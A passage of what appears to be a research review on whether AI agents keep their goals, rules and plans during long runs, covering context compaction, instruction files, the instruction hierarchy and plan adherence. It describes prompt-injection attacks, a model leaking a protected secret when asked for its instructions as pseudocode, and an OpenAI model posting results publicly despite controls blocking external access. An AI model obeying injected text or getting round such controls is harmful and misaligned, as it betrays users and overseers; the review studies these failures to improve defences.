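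Min and colleagues can't fully say whether the summaries omitted the agent's progress, distorted it or included it in a form the model failed to use. Their limits of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens are also far tighter than those of most coding agents. Salle and colleagues used much higher limits and tasks in which progress was saved in files, and found little change in the scores of the two models with the largest contexts. Loss of progress is probably most serious when the context is small and the work leaves few traces the agent can check.

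### When the goal is in memory but not in the context

A goal saved on disk can still fail to reach the model. In a long-term memory like Smallville's, the software saves notes to a store, ranks them against the current situation, and inserts only the highest-ranked ones into the context.

Ranking by similarity works well for facts but less well for rules. A ticket about a broken printer should bring up earlier notes about printers, but it may miss the rule "never contact customers directly", which applies to the ticket but has little in common with it. Under Smallville's scoring, a rule that had gone unretrieved for a week would keep only about 43% of its recency score. Each failure to retrieve it would therefore make the next failure more likely, unless the model had rated the rule as very important.

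Zerhoudi and colleagues measured how many rules such searches miss. They mixed 33 passages of a retailer's policy with 1,000 scientific documents and wrote 50 queries, to each of which an average of 12 rules applied. A keyword search returned 43% of the applicable rules in its top 20 results, and a search by meaning returned 67%. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose from the 100 best candidates, it ranked 61% of the applicable rules in its top 20. These results may overstate how well the methods work in practice, since scientific documents are easy to distinguish from retail policy. A real help desk would have thousands of notes about customers, which a search could return instead of the rules about customers.

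A search can also return notes that disagree. In March the manager might have banned all contact with customers, then in June allowed automated updates. *MemConflict* (2026) tests memory systems on simulated conversations that span many sessions and contain such conflicts. To answer correctly, a system has to find information that is current, factually right and applicable to the situation. The test scores both how the system ranks the memories and its final answer, which helps show whether it failed to retrieve the right note or failed to use it.

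*Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) instead gives the system several conflicting sources at once and also measures whether it declines to answer when it should. Both tests mainly concern information about people, so they show how to test a memory for conflicting goals but provide little evidence about how agents would act on those goals.

### What helps

Asking the model to preserve the rules is clearly not enough. Salle and colleagues and Zerhoudi and colleagues both did this in their prompts, and the summaries still lost many rules.

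With *pinning*, the model no longer decides whether the rules are kept, because the harness stores them separately and inserts them unchanged after every compaction. In Chen's main experiment, this reduced violations from 30% to zero and added about 47 tokens. It didn't make the agents too cautious either. They completed 99% of permitted actions with pinned rules, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the conversation.

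Placing a rule in the system prompt worked equally well in a smaller test, because the harness didn't compact that text. When the same rule was a user instruction or a memory entry, compaction raised violations by 50 and 45 percentage points respectively. Using the system prompt is the simplest remedy for anyone who controls it, but it doesn't cover instructions that a user gives during the work.

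To pin a rule, the harness first has to identify it as a rule. Zerhoudi and colleagues label each line before compression as a constraint, a procedure, a belief, a preference or a record of an event. Their software then keeps constraints and procedures unchanged and compresses the rest. All the labelled constraints survived when it halved the files, and 80% survived when it cut them to a tenth. In a separate comparison, software that compressed the text first and then restored whatever looked like a rule kept 83% and 60% respectively.

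The perfect score counts only the rules that the classifier had recognised. One of the classifiers, gpt-5.4-mini, found 88% of the rules that a person had labelled, but only 62% of those phrased as facts, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". Asking it instead whether some action would become unsafe without the sentence raised the 62% to 90%. A help-desk manager can make a rule easier to recognise by writing "never contact customers" instead of "account managers handle customer contact".

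Applied to memory search, the same approach puts applicable rules into the context first, then fills the remaining space by relevance. It returned 96% of the applicable rules in the top 20 results and all of them in the top 50. But Zerhoudi and colleagues used the same topic tags to select the rules and to decide which ones applied, so a perfect score was nearly guaranteed. In practice, the method's performance would depend on the accuracy of the tags.

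*Re-reading the file* can work in two ways. The harness can reload the goal file after each compaction, as Claude Code does with its main project file, which should have the same effect as pinning. Or it can give the agent only the location of the text, so the agent has to notice that something is missing and look it up. Salle and colleagues tested a version of the second method by saving the full history to disk and putting its location in the summary. This did not improve task scores for any model, and on one benchmark GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They did not measure whether it helped agents recover lost rules.

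Better summaries help agents keep track of progress. Min and colleagues compared summaries by how many failed or repeated actions followed them, then had a model use the better and worse examples to rewrite the summary prompt. With a context of about 4,000 tokens, the task completion rate was 71.4% with OpenClaw's prompt, 77.1% with the rewritten prompt and 85.7% without compression. The rewritten prompt raised another model's completion rate, that of Kimi-K2.7-Code, from 46.1% to 84.5%, slightly above its rate with the full history.

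The best arrangement for the help desk would combine these methods. The harness would insert the three sentences of the goal file after every compaction, and ordinary code would record the daily medians in a file and add the latest count to the inserted text. The manager would still need to update the goal file whenever she changed her mind in conversation, because otherwise the harness would keep inserting the outdated rule.

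## Do coding agents carry out the instructions in project files?

A rule in Claude Code's main project file should stay in the context even after compaction, but it is less clear whether agents follow such rules. Project instruction files are useful for studying this because thousands of them are public, along with the code that agents wrote while each file was in force. They mostly provide evidence about whether agents follow constraints and working methods, since a coding agent's goal, such as fixing a bug, usually comes from the user's request.

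### What developers write

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) covers 22,854 popular and recently active projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In October 2026, 6,006 of them (26.3%) had an AGENTS.md or a CLAUDE.md in their top folder, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular. Where a project had both, CLAUDE.md usually just pointed to AGENTS.md, which made sense because Claude Code could not read AGENTS.md on its own until 18 September 2026.

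The median project gives its agents 818 words of instructions. Zarzycki used language models to split the text into 341,852 statements and label them. In a typical project, about half of the statements are rules, and most of the rest describe the project. Almost half of the projects require the agent to verify its work before declaring it done, and 78% prohibit something. No reason is given for 74% of instructions. The labels are rough. On 60 statements that Zarzycki labelled by hand, the models' labels matched the hand labels about 82% of the time on whether a statement was a rule or a description, but less than half the time on its broad subject.

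An earlier study, *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025), covered 2,303 files from projects where agents already contributed code. Of the 332 files the researchers labelled by hand, about three quarters contained instructions on testing and 71% on coding details such as style, but only 15% mentioned security. Developers had changed between 59% and 67% of the files more than once, depending on the agent, and they added far more text than they deleted. They evidently expect the wording to matter, but their edits don't show that it affects what agents do.

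### Agreement is not influence

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues also claim that the instructions "directly govern" the structure and style of the code that agents write. Their example is a project whose AGENTS.md specifies Python's standard style guide, four-space indentation and constants in capital letters. A later *commit* (a saved set of changes) by an agent matches these rules.

This is weak evidence, because a model trained on a lot of Python code would probably write in the standard style anyway. The capitalised names in the published excerpt are also the names of environment variables, which programmers write in capitals by convention.

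The file may also agree with the code because someone based the file on the code. Several coding agents have a command that reads a project and drafts an instruction file for it, and Zarzycki found signs of such a command in 15.8% of the projects with instruction files. If an agent later copies the style of the existing code, its work will match the file even if it ignores the file. Xu and Wu's experiment avoided this problem by making the file and the code disagree.

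Two before-and-after comparisons in *Agent READMEs* are more convincing. In one project, Claude Code broke the four-space rule in 61% of the lines it added before developers wrote the rule down, and in 11% afterwards. In a project that used another coding agent, GitHub Copilot, the rate fell from 20% to 8%.

These drops may well be due to the rule, but the first comparison has only 342 lines from before the change. Developers may also have installed a formatting tool or switched to a newer model at about the same time. People tend to write down a rule when breaches are unusually common, so breaches might have become less common anyway. The researchers say that two cases can't establish the cause, so "directly govern" is too strong.

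### A rule that agents don't follow by habit

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) measured a file's influence with a rule that no agent would follow by accident. The rule required Claude Code to begin every function (a block of code that does one job) it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked", supposedly for an internal audit. Software checked each function for the comment. The experiment ran 1,650 sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, on five tasks such as adding a button or building a dashboard.

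The comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions without the file and in 67.7% with it in the standard set-up, so the degree of governing is 67.7 percentage points. This is much better evidence of influence than matching indentation, but it is a poor result for a rule so easy that the agent can hardly have misunderstood it.

McMillan also varied four features of the files:

| Feature | Versions | Functions with the comment |
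|---|---|---|
| Length of the main file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Lines 2, 63, 128, 187 and 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of instruction files | One, two and four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradictory rule in a second file | Absent and present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. A further analysis favoured no effect by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for contradiction. The experiment could not rule out effects smaller than about 6 percentage points for position and number of files. This study gives developers no reason to worry about length up to 500 lines, although they are often told to keep these files short. I am more cautious about the contradiction result, because it rests on one pair of rules, and the rule about the audit comment was much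 more specific than the general ban on comments inside functions.

The task made a much bigger difference. Agents marked 71.3% of functions when they built a new dashboard but only 45.1% when they reorganised an existing sidebar, although the two tasks involved similar numbers of functions. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 4.6, the more capable model, marked 54.9% of functions in the standard set-up.

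Compliance also fell during sessions, with the odds dropping by an average of 5.6% with each further function. McMillan noticed this only after collecting the data, and the pattern varied between tasks. On the dashboard task, agents marked 98% of the functions in component files (reusable parts of a page) when they were among the first three in a session, but only 14% from the sixteenth onwards. On a user login task, compliance did not decline overall. The fall resembles goal drift, but McMillan did not test what caused it.

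The agent mentioned the rule in about 10% of sessions. In those sessions it marked 72% of functions, compared with 63% in the others, so it often failed to apply the rule even after mentioning it.

### Thousands of real rules

An audit comment is an artificial rule, and agents may treat real ones differently. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, therefore examined rules that developers had written for their own projects. They matched 621 versions of instruction files to the commits agents made while each version was in effect, which yielded 6,541 commits from 268 projects that used Copilot, Claude Code or Codex.

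Nobody could check so many instructions by hand, so the researchers turned them into small programs:

1. A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions and kept the 6,552 that plainly asked for a concrete action and would leave evidence in the project. This excluded rules such as "run the linter" (a program that checks code for faults), because the finished code doesn't show whether the agent ran it.
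2. For each remaining instruction, a second model wrote ten checking programs and ten test cases. Each test case paired an invented commit that followed the rule with one that broke it.
3. The researchers accepted a program if it handled at least two test cases correctly and at least one other program largely agreed with it. They obtained an accepted program for 4,123 instructions.
4. They ran each program on the commits that touched a relevant type of file. Only 2,053 instructions had any such commits.

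The study therefore covers about 14% of the original candidates, and it says little about whether agents follow procedures step by step.

On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied. They followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and only 8.3% in some but not all. This split is partly due to small samples, since a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant commit and could score only 0% or 100%. But even among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86% scored 0% or 100%.

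| Group | Instructions checked | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Building and running the software | 62 | 69.9% |
| Coding details | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Configuration | 99 | 56.3% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% |
| Development process, such as commit formats | 50 | 34.0% |
| *All instructions for Copilot* | 1,137 | 66.0% |
| *All instructions for Claude Code* | 799 | 52.2% |
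| *All instructions for Codex* | 117 | 51.2% |

Most of the differences between categories are uncertain. When Voria and colleagues excluded instructions with few commits, the only category difference that remained significant was between coding details and testing. Copilot's lead over Claude Code also remained, but the agents worked on different projects under different rules, so this doesn't show that Copilot follows instructions more reliably.

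The checking programs are the study's main weakness. One of the researchers read 94 accepted programs and found that 27 did not check the instruction properly. The most common mistake was treating an example as the rule. If a file tells agents to give tests descriptive names, "such as test_login", a faulty program might require every test to have that exact name and fail almost every commit. Other programs report compliance whenever they find no evidence of a breach, so they may pass almost every commit. Both kinds of error would make the split between "always" and "never" look sharper than it is. Voria and colleagues say at one point that the true rate of non-compliance can only be higher than they report, but the overly strict programs would make the reported rate too high.

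Results also depend on how strict a correct check is. In McMillan's experiment, agents added the required comment to about two thirds of functions, but only 34% of the sessions with a file had no omissions. A program that required the comment on every function would therefore have failed most of these sessions, even though the agents usually followed the rule.

Finally, the study has no baseline, because Voria and colleagues did not observe agents working without each instruction. Even when agents always followed an instruction, the study can't show how much effect it had, since they may have done the same without it. The study is better evidence of where instruction files fail, because an instruction that agents never followed did not govern those commits as its author wanted, provided the program checked it correctly. To learn more about the instructions that agents did follow, researchers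 would have to delete real rules one at a time and run the same tasks again.

Even then, they could miss some reasons for failure. An agent may never have loaded the file, or it may have rejected a rule that conflicted with values it learned in training, as GPT-5 mini did with the rule to send raw user data.

### Following the file without doing better

An agent can follow an instruction file faithfully without performing any better on its tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help agents fix bugs and add features. The study used 300 tasks from popular Python projects that had no instruction files, and 138 from 12 less-known projects whose developers had written their own. Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code attempted the tasks with no file or with a file that the agent had generated itself. They also attempted the 138 tasks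 with the developers' files. A task counted as solved if the new code passed all the tests.

Generated files lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5% on the popular projects and 2% on the others. Developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Costs clearly rose. Generated files raised them by 20% and 23% on the two sets of tasks, and developers' files raised Claude Code's average cost per task from $1.15 to $1.30.

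Gloaguen and colleagues found that the agents generally followed the instructions, and they think this is why costs rose. Agents with a file explored more of the project and ran more tests, but the file had no clear effect on whether they succeeded. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may benefit more from such files.

Evidence is mixed on whether project files save agents time and tokens. Voria and colleagues cite a study by Lulla and colleagues in which agents with an AGENTS.md file took 28.6% less time and used 16.6% fewer tokens. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, points out that research reporting such savings for Codex did not control for how the text reached the model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists the experiments by Khatri and by Gloaguen and colleagues among the null or conflicting results.

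Better results would not prove that agents had followed a file, either. Zarzycki mentions a preprint in which random rules helped coding agents as much as carefully chosen ones. If that result holds up, part of a file's benefit may come from having rules, whatever they require.

Passing tests is also a narrow measure of usefulness, because many rules in these files concern things that tests don't check, such as the format of commit messages or whether to disclose the use of AI. McMillan's audit comment is an extreme case. After accounting for the task, he found no detectable link between how often agents added the comment and how many tests their code passed, but a company might still need the comments for an audit.

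Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to leave out generated overviews and include only what an agent needs and can't find in the project's ordinary documentation, such as unusual conventions. This advice is sensible and should also make the file's influence easier to see. But developers should judge each rule by its own purpose. The help desk's ban on contacting customers might well make waits longer, and a manager who judged it only by waiting times would delete it.

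## Which text wins when written instructions conflict?

A help-desk agent may have conflicting written instructions. Its goal file bans contact with customers, but a service agreement in a shared folder requires a phone call within an hour, and a ticket ends "please ring me today". Most developers settle such conflicts with the *instruction hierarchy*, a rule that system prompts outrank users' messages, which outrank text from tools. Under this rule the ban prevails, because the agreement and the ticket arrive only as tool output. Whether an agent obeys the rule depends on its training.

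### How models learn the ranking

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed the rule in *The Instruction Hierarchy* as a defence against *prompt injection*, in which someone plants an instruction in text that a model will read. In their example, an email assistant opens a message containing an order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. They compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full privileges, and argued that models needed levels of privilege like those in operating systems.

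A model has to tell which lower-ranked instructions conflict with higher-ranked ones, because it would be useless if it ignored all lower-ranked text. If the system prompt makes the model a car salesman and a user asks it to speak Spanish, it should answer in Spanish. If the user tells it to become a gardening helper, it should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it has no other way to continue.

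Wallace and colleagues generated training examples with compatible instructions and with conflicting ones. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, put the parts in messages of different rank, and trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranked text. They counted every instruction in tool output as conflicting. After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo was much more resistant to attacks, including some kinds that the examples didn't cover, but it also refused some harmless requests.

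*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that trains models to work out which instruction takes precedence before they answer. The training used about 7,000 tasks, half of them with conflicting instructions. In one conflict, the system prompt requires at least eight highlighted sections and the user asks for no special formatting. Simple code rewards the model if its answer meets the system prompt's requirement.

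On a test of conflicting instructions, this training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 46% to 63%. For the newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, adding a short reminder of the ranking to the prompt had already raised the score from 71% to 91%, and the training raised it only to 92.5%. Some models can evidently apply the ranking but often don't without a reminder.

### The label is one more input

The harness sends the model one long sequence of tokens, with markers showing where each message begins and its role, such as "system" or "user". These markers affect the model's output only as far as training has taught the model to respond to them. They cannot enforce a rule the way an operating system can block a program from opening a file, whatever the program contains.

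A system prompt usually comes first, has the system role and reads like a policy, and any of these could give it influence. To measure how much each matters, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, kept the wording of each instruction fixed and varied its position, its role and a text label such as "Operator policy for this deployment". They tested 14 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. Each of the 1,080 scenarios had up to five incompatible options, such as five ways to write the names of data fields, so ordinary code could identify which instruction the model had followed.

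Order had a large effect. Among replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions, 72% to 95% followed the first when both were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% did when they were in separate messages.

Putting a policy in the system role protected it less than the hierarchy requires. The Qwen 3 models followed an operator's policy at the start of the system message in 6% to 17% of its conflicts with later text, and Qwen 3.5 did so in 12% to 42%. The two gpt-oss models followed it in 63% and 76%. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow the hierarchy, which probably explains much of the difference, although the families also differ in other ways.

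When the task was to call a tool or write a file, every model followed the policy over a conflicting instruction less often when the policy was in the real system message than when it was labelled text in a user message. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. The comparison is flawed because moving the policy out of the system message also changed its position relative to the tool definitions, which are in that message. The instructions were mostly single invented lines, and the study did not include Claude or OpenAI's commercial models. The results show that a role label can be weak, but they may not apply to every agent.

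The evidence on coding agents is more favourable to the hierarchy. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot with four conflicts and nine models. The models generally followed system prompts, project files and users' instructions over descriptions of tools and skills (reusable sets of instructions). An instruction's depth in the prompt did not explain this order.

### How often the higher-ranked text wins

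*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) measured how well 32 model configurations obeyed the hierarchy in 2,323 conflicts, each run five times. In some, a user asks the model to break a rule in the system prompt, such as a ban on a particular word. In others, the model is doing a task for a user when it finds a contrary instruction in a tool's output, such as a product description.

| Model | System prompt over user | User over tool output |
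|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| *Average of all 32* | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The models succeeded on more than 96% of similar tasks without a conflict, so general incompetence does not explain the failures. All six models in the table now have successors, but the gaps between them are still a reason for operators to test the model they use. Grok 4.20's results show that obedience to the system prompt is a poor guide to how a model treats tool output. High scores on such tests are also weak evidence of how a model will behave over long runs, since obedience to the hierarchy predicted goal drift poorly in the share-trading experiments.

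When tool output contained a contrary instruction, models still refused to disclose protected information 80% of the time and to take unauthorised actions 78% of the time. They kept to the proper form of the answer, such as its language, only 50% of the time. Safety training may account for some of this difference, since it does little to prevent a harmless change of language. The 50% figure may therefore be a better measure of how well ranking instructions by source works on its own.

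A stricter system prompt, with a detailed warning about untrusted tool output, raised the average score for keeping to the user's task from 63% to 76%. Grok 4.20's score rose from 31% to 89%, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite improved only from 32% to 35%.

Real agents often need more priority levels than system, user and tool. A coding project may have instruction files in several folders, each written by a different team. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) reports that no earlier published method trained models on more than three or four levels.

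*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 853 tasks with up to 12 levels of priority. Each instruction has a number, and the prompt includes a rule that the instruction with the lower number overrides the other in a conflict. A typical coding task has twelve style rules, about six of which should prevail. One might require four-space indentation while another requires tabs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 42.7% of tasks, followed by GPT-5.4 with 39.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%.

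These scores make the models look worse at judging priority than they are, because one mistake fails the whole task. A model that followed each of six rules 87% of the time, independently, would pass only about 43% of tasks. A better comparison is between tasks with the same number of winning rules. Accuracy on these was 7 to 24 percentage points lower, depending on the model, with twelve levels and up to eleven conflicts than with six levels and no conflicts.

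The way the prompt expressed rank also affected performance. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 each scored about 8 percentage points lower on coding tasks when higher numbers marked higher priority than when lower numbers did, although the order of priority was equally clear. GPT-5.4's score on the coding tasks rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at a high reasoning setting.

### Where reasoning models fail

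A model that follows a lower-ranked instruction over a higher-ranked one may have lost track of the higher-ranked instruction, misjudged which takes priority, or judged correctly but acted otherwise. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, tried to separate these failures in Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose written reasoning they could examine. They placed a rule in the system prompt, inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges, and then had the user ask for something that would break the rule. When the model complied, a second model read its reasoning and identified the first faulty step.

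Failures generally became more common as more text separated the conflicting instructions. With no exchanges in between, Qwen mostly misjudged which instruction had priority when the conflict was about a rule such as casing or word count. With more text in between, it increasingly failed to recall the rule. When Claude failed on security tasks, it had usually recognized the instruction it should follow but didn't follow it. In one example, the system prompt forbade the model to reveal a secret code, and the user asked for the system instructions as pseudocode. The model noted in its reasoning that the code must not appear, but included it in its answer.

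This diagnosis assumes that the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, which it may not. Another test avoids that assumption. Gemma had a system prompt requiring it to respond only in English, and the user then asked it to rewrite a reply in French. It kept to English in 61.7% of cases after one intervening exchange and in none after eight. But when the researchers asked it directly whether the request conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, it answered correctly almost every time.

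Kariyappa and Suh used this ability to reduce the failures by having the model draft a reply, check it against the higher-ranked instructions and rewrite it if necessary. This reduced failures on the formatting and wording rules by 81% to 99% across Gemma, Claude and GPT-5.3, while increasing the median response time by 48%. It reduced GPT-5.3's failures by only 30% against attacks that adapted to the model's replies.

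### When the file wins too easily

In these benchmarks, the higher-ranked text is always the right one to follow. In Xu and Wu's coding experiment, the higher-ranked text was an instruction file that had gone out of date, so following it was a mistake. Without the extra sentence giving code precedence, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the file and 4.2% followed the code.

Each convention appeared in the file in some projects and in the code in others, so a general preference for one style can't explain this result. This design also lets us roughly apply the formula for governing. Swapping the two conventions changed about 86% of choices to match the file, even though the code always used the opposite convention.

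The harnesses help give the file this authority. Anthropic's documentation describes CLAUDE.md as context, but Claude Code presents it to the model with the words "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior" and an order to follow them exactly. Codex delivers AGENTS.md in a similar message without that emphasis, yet it followed the file more often than Claude Code did (93.9% against 86.4%), so the forceful wording isn't necessary for the effect. In both products, the model reads the existing code only as tool output.

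Xu and Wu conclude that the agents follow the outdated file because they are trained to rank instructions above tool output. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by delivering the file as tool output or the code's convention as an instruction. A simpler explanation is that "use print()" is an order and existing code is only an example, so agents might favour the order wherever it appeared.

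Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, removing a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Teams may often leave such mismatches between file and code uncorrected. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which developers never changed 73.8% of AI configuration files after first saving them.

The added sentence reversed most of the agents' choices and ended the rewrites. All tests passed, and both agents reported the conflicts they found in every run. But the sentence would cause the opposite problem if a team had adopted a new convention and updated the file but not yet changed the code, because agents would keep copying the old style. The experiment didn't include that case.

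An outdated file can therefore govern an agent too strongly, and better training in the hierarchy could make this worse.

### When the project's instructions prevail

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case in which a model followed a project's written instructions when it should not have. The internal model, designed to work alone for long periods, took on a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had an instruction to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The project's instructions were for contributors to submit results publicly on GitHub, and the model did so despite controls intended to block external access.

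The project's instructions would normally reach a model as tool output, so under the hierarchy the instruction about Slack should have taken priority. OpenAI's account doesn't establish whether the model lost track of that instruction, misjudged its priority or decided to break it, and each of these problems would need a different fix.

OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which fits Kariyappa and Suh's finding that rules have less effect as text accumulates after them. It reports that training the model to remember instructions kept it aligned for longer. But OpenAI gives no figures for the effect of this training, and it began monitoring whole runs in the same period, so outsiders can't easily evaluate the reported improvement.

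### Which document is "the" stored goal?

The experiments show that agents often follow something other than the highest-ranked document, so defining the stored goal as whatever that document requires would describe only what the agent should follow. Under the definition of governing, changing each document in turn and observing which choices change would show what the agent does follow. At the help desk, editing the goal file might affect whether the agent emails customers, while editing the service agreement might affect which tickets it handles first. Each document would then govern part of the agent's behaviour, and neither would be the whole goal.

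Testing documents in pairs is not enough to predict which one wins when three or more conflict. Laddha and colleagues show that two models can follow each instruction over each other one at the same rates in paired tests, yet differ in which one wins when three instructions conflict. A manager who has tested the ban against the service agreement and against customers' requests still has to test all three together.

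A document can also get its authority from another document. McCauley and colleagues give the example of a system prompt that requires the agent to obey an authenticated permission checker, which makes the checker's decision binding even though it arrives as tool output. Xu and Wu's sentence gives existing code authority in the same way. If the help-desk manager adds "follow the service agreement on urgent tickets" to the goal file, the agreement becomes part of the agent's goal, and anyone who can edit the agreement can change that goal without editing the goal file.

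The stored goal is therefore best understood as all the documents that have authority over the agent, and any text that determines which prevails in a conflict. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hope that people could learn an agent's goal by reading its file, but this depends on the order of priority being written down. If nobody has written down whether the ban or the service agreement takes priority, the answer depends on the model's training and on how the harness arranges the text, and people can't learn it by reading the documents.

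## Do agents follow the plans they are given or declare?

A manager who has decided which document takes priority still can't predict from it what the agent will do next. The agent's plan should be a better guide. Suppose the help-desk agent reads its goal file and writes a plan: sort the waiting tickets by age, assign the oldest to staff who have time, rewrite the help page on password resets, and check the median wait. The manager reads and approves it.

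A person's approval of an agent's plan is useful only if the plan serves the goal and the agent follows the plan. Either condition can fail without the other. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) score the two separately, as plan quality and plan adherence. Of the 281 errors that experts had marked in 59 runs of a web-research agent, they classified 65 as failures to follow the plan and 14 as faults in the plan itself, though some errors fell into more than one category.

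### Plans as summaries of habit

An agent's actions may match its plan only because both come from the same habit. For example, training on thousands of bug fixes may teach a model to find the fault, reproduce it, repair it and test the repair. The model will probably list those four steps when asked for a plan, but it would also take them without one. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites research by Barez and colleagues for the claim that agents' plans can be plausible justifications that don't determine the outcome.

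Written reasoning can affect what a model does next. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) reports a test on 400 pairs of possible actions from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. When the researchers inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action, the original model took that action in 81.75% of cases. After the model was trained to compare actions, it did so in 28.25%. The influence of written reasoning therefore depends on the model's weights. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) also found that altering the reasoning text strongly changed the preferred action. Yet in three of the paper's examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction and then chose that direction.

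These experiments examine the reasoning just before an action. A plan has to keep affecting the agent's actions for dozens of steps, and testing whether it does requires changing the plan and observing the whole run.

### Eight versions of one plan

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) tested different versions of the plan in SWE-agent, an open-source coding harness whose system prompt contains a plan for fixing bugs. The standard plan has four phases: navigation (finding the relevant code), reproduction (writing a test that shows the bug), patching (repairing the code) and validation (testing the repair). The study also ran the agent with no plan and with six variations on the standard one. Two left out a phase, either reproduction or validation. One added extra runs of the project's existing tests, one added a closing summary, one put patching before reproduction, and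 one repeated the standard plan every five steps.

Four models worked on 497 real bugs from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified and 31 from the harder SWE-bench Pro. With repeat runs, this produced 21,120 trajectories. Software assigned each action to a phase, and its labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two researchers on a sample of 320 actions. The study then calculates three scores for each run:

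coverage = planned phases that occur / all planned phases

order = most planned phases that first occur in the planned order / all planned phases

fidelity = planned phases / (planned phases + kinds of unplanned phase that occur)

Overall compliance is the cube root of the product of coverage, order and fidelity. An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits has a coverage of 0.5, an order score of 0.5 and a fidelity of 1, so its compliance is 0.63. Returning to an earlier phase does not lower the score, because only the first occurrence of each phase counts towards order.

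With the standard plan, Devstral-small, a coding model from Mistral, consistently followed the phases in order but added work of its own. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. DeepSeek-V3 rarely did anything outside the plan but skipped parts of it, and DeepSeek-R1 complied least.

Without any plan, Devstral-small still mostly went through the same four phases, so much of its high compliance was default behavior. But the two DeepSeek models mostly only navigated and patched. Removing the plan also reduced the number of bugs they fixed much more than it did for Devstral-small or GPT-5 mini. The plan therefore seems to have influenced the DeepSeek models more, even though their compliance scores were lower.

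The reordered plan most clearly tests whether agents follow instructions or habit. Devstral-small kept reproducing bugs before patching them, although the plan now put patching before reproduction. Its average order score on the bugs it fixed was 0.75, exactly what an agent would get by following the old order. Its overall compliance on those bugs was still 0.84, because the old and new plans contain the same four phases. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from navigation to patching, but it also did that without a plan.

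### Why a poor plan can be worse than none

Agents given a plan with a phase missing did worse overall than agents given no plan. If agents ignored plans and worked from habit, an incomplete plan should not have hurt their performance. GPT-5 mini, for example, usually tests its repairs without being told to, which lets it catch bad patches and try again. Its success rate fell sharply when the plan omitted validation, evidently because the plan led it to test less.

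DeepSeek-R1's results are weaker evidence for this. When the plan omitted reproduction, the model wrote tool requests in the wrong format on 349 bugs, and the harness eventually ended those runs. The same happened on 413 bugs when the plan only added a summary at the end, which is unlikely to have misled the model about the bug. The plan's text clearly affected R1, but it didn't govern R1 in the sense used in this report, because no version of the plan included malformed tool requests.

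Following a good plan does not always help, either. After excluding bugs with inconsistent results across repeat runs, Liu and colleagues found 31 cases across the four models in which a model fixed the bug only when it had no plan. In the cases they inspected, the agent with the standard plan wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug, then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and patched the bug correctly. Liu and colleagues note that the model may have seen the solution in training.

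These results suggest that a plan can add steps a model tends to skip and suppress steps it would otherwise take, but that a model with a strong trained workflow often follows that workflow instead. The study used models from 2025 or earlier. Its "poor" plans were incomplete, so it did not test how agents respond to a plan that is complete but wrong.

### Reminders

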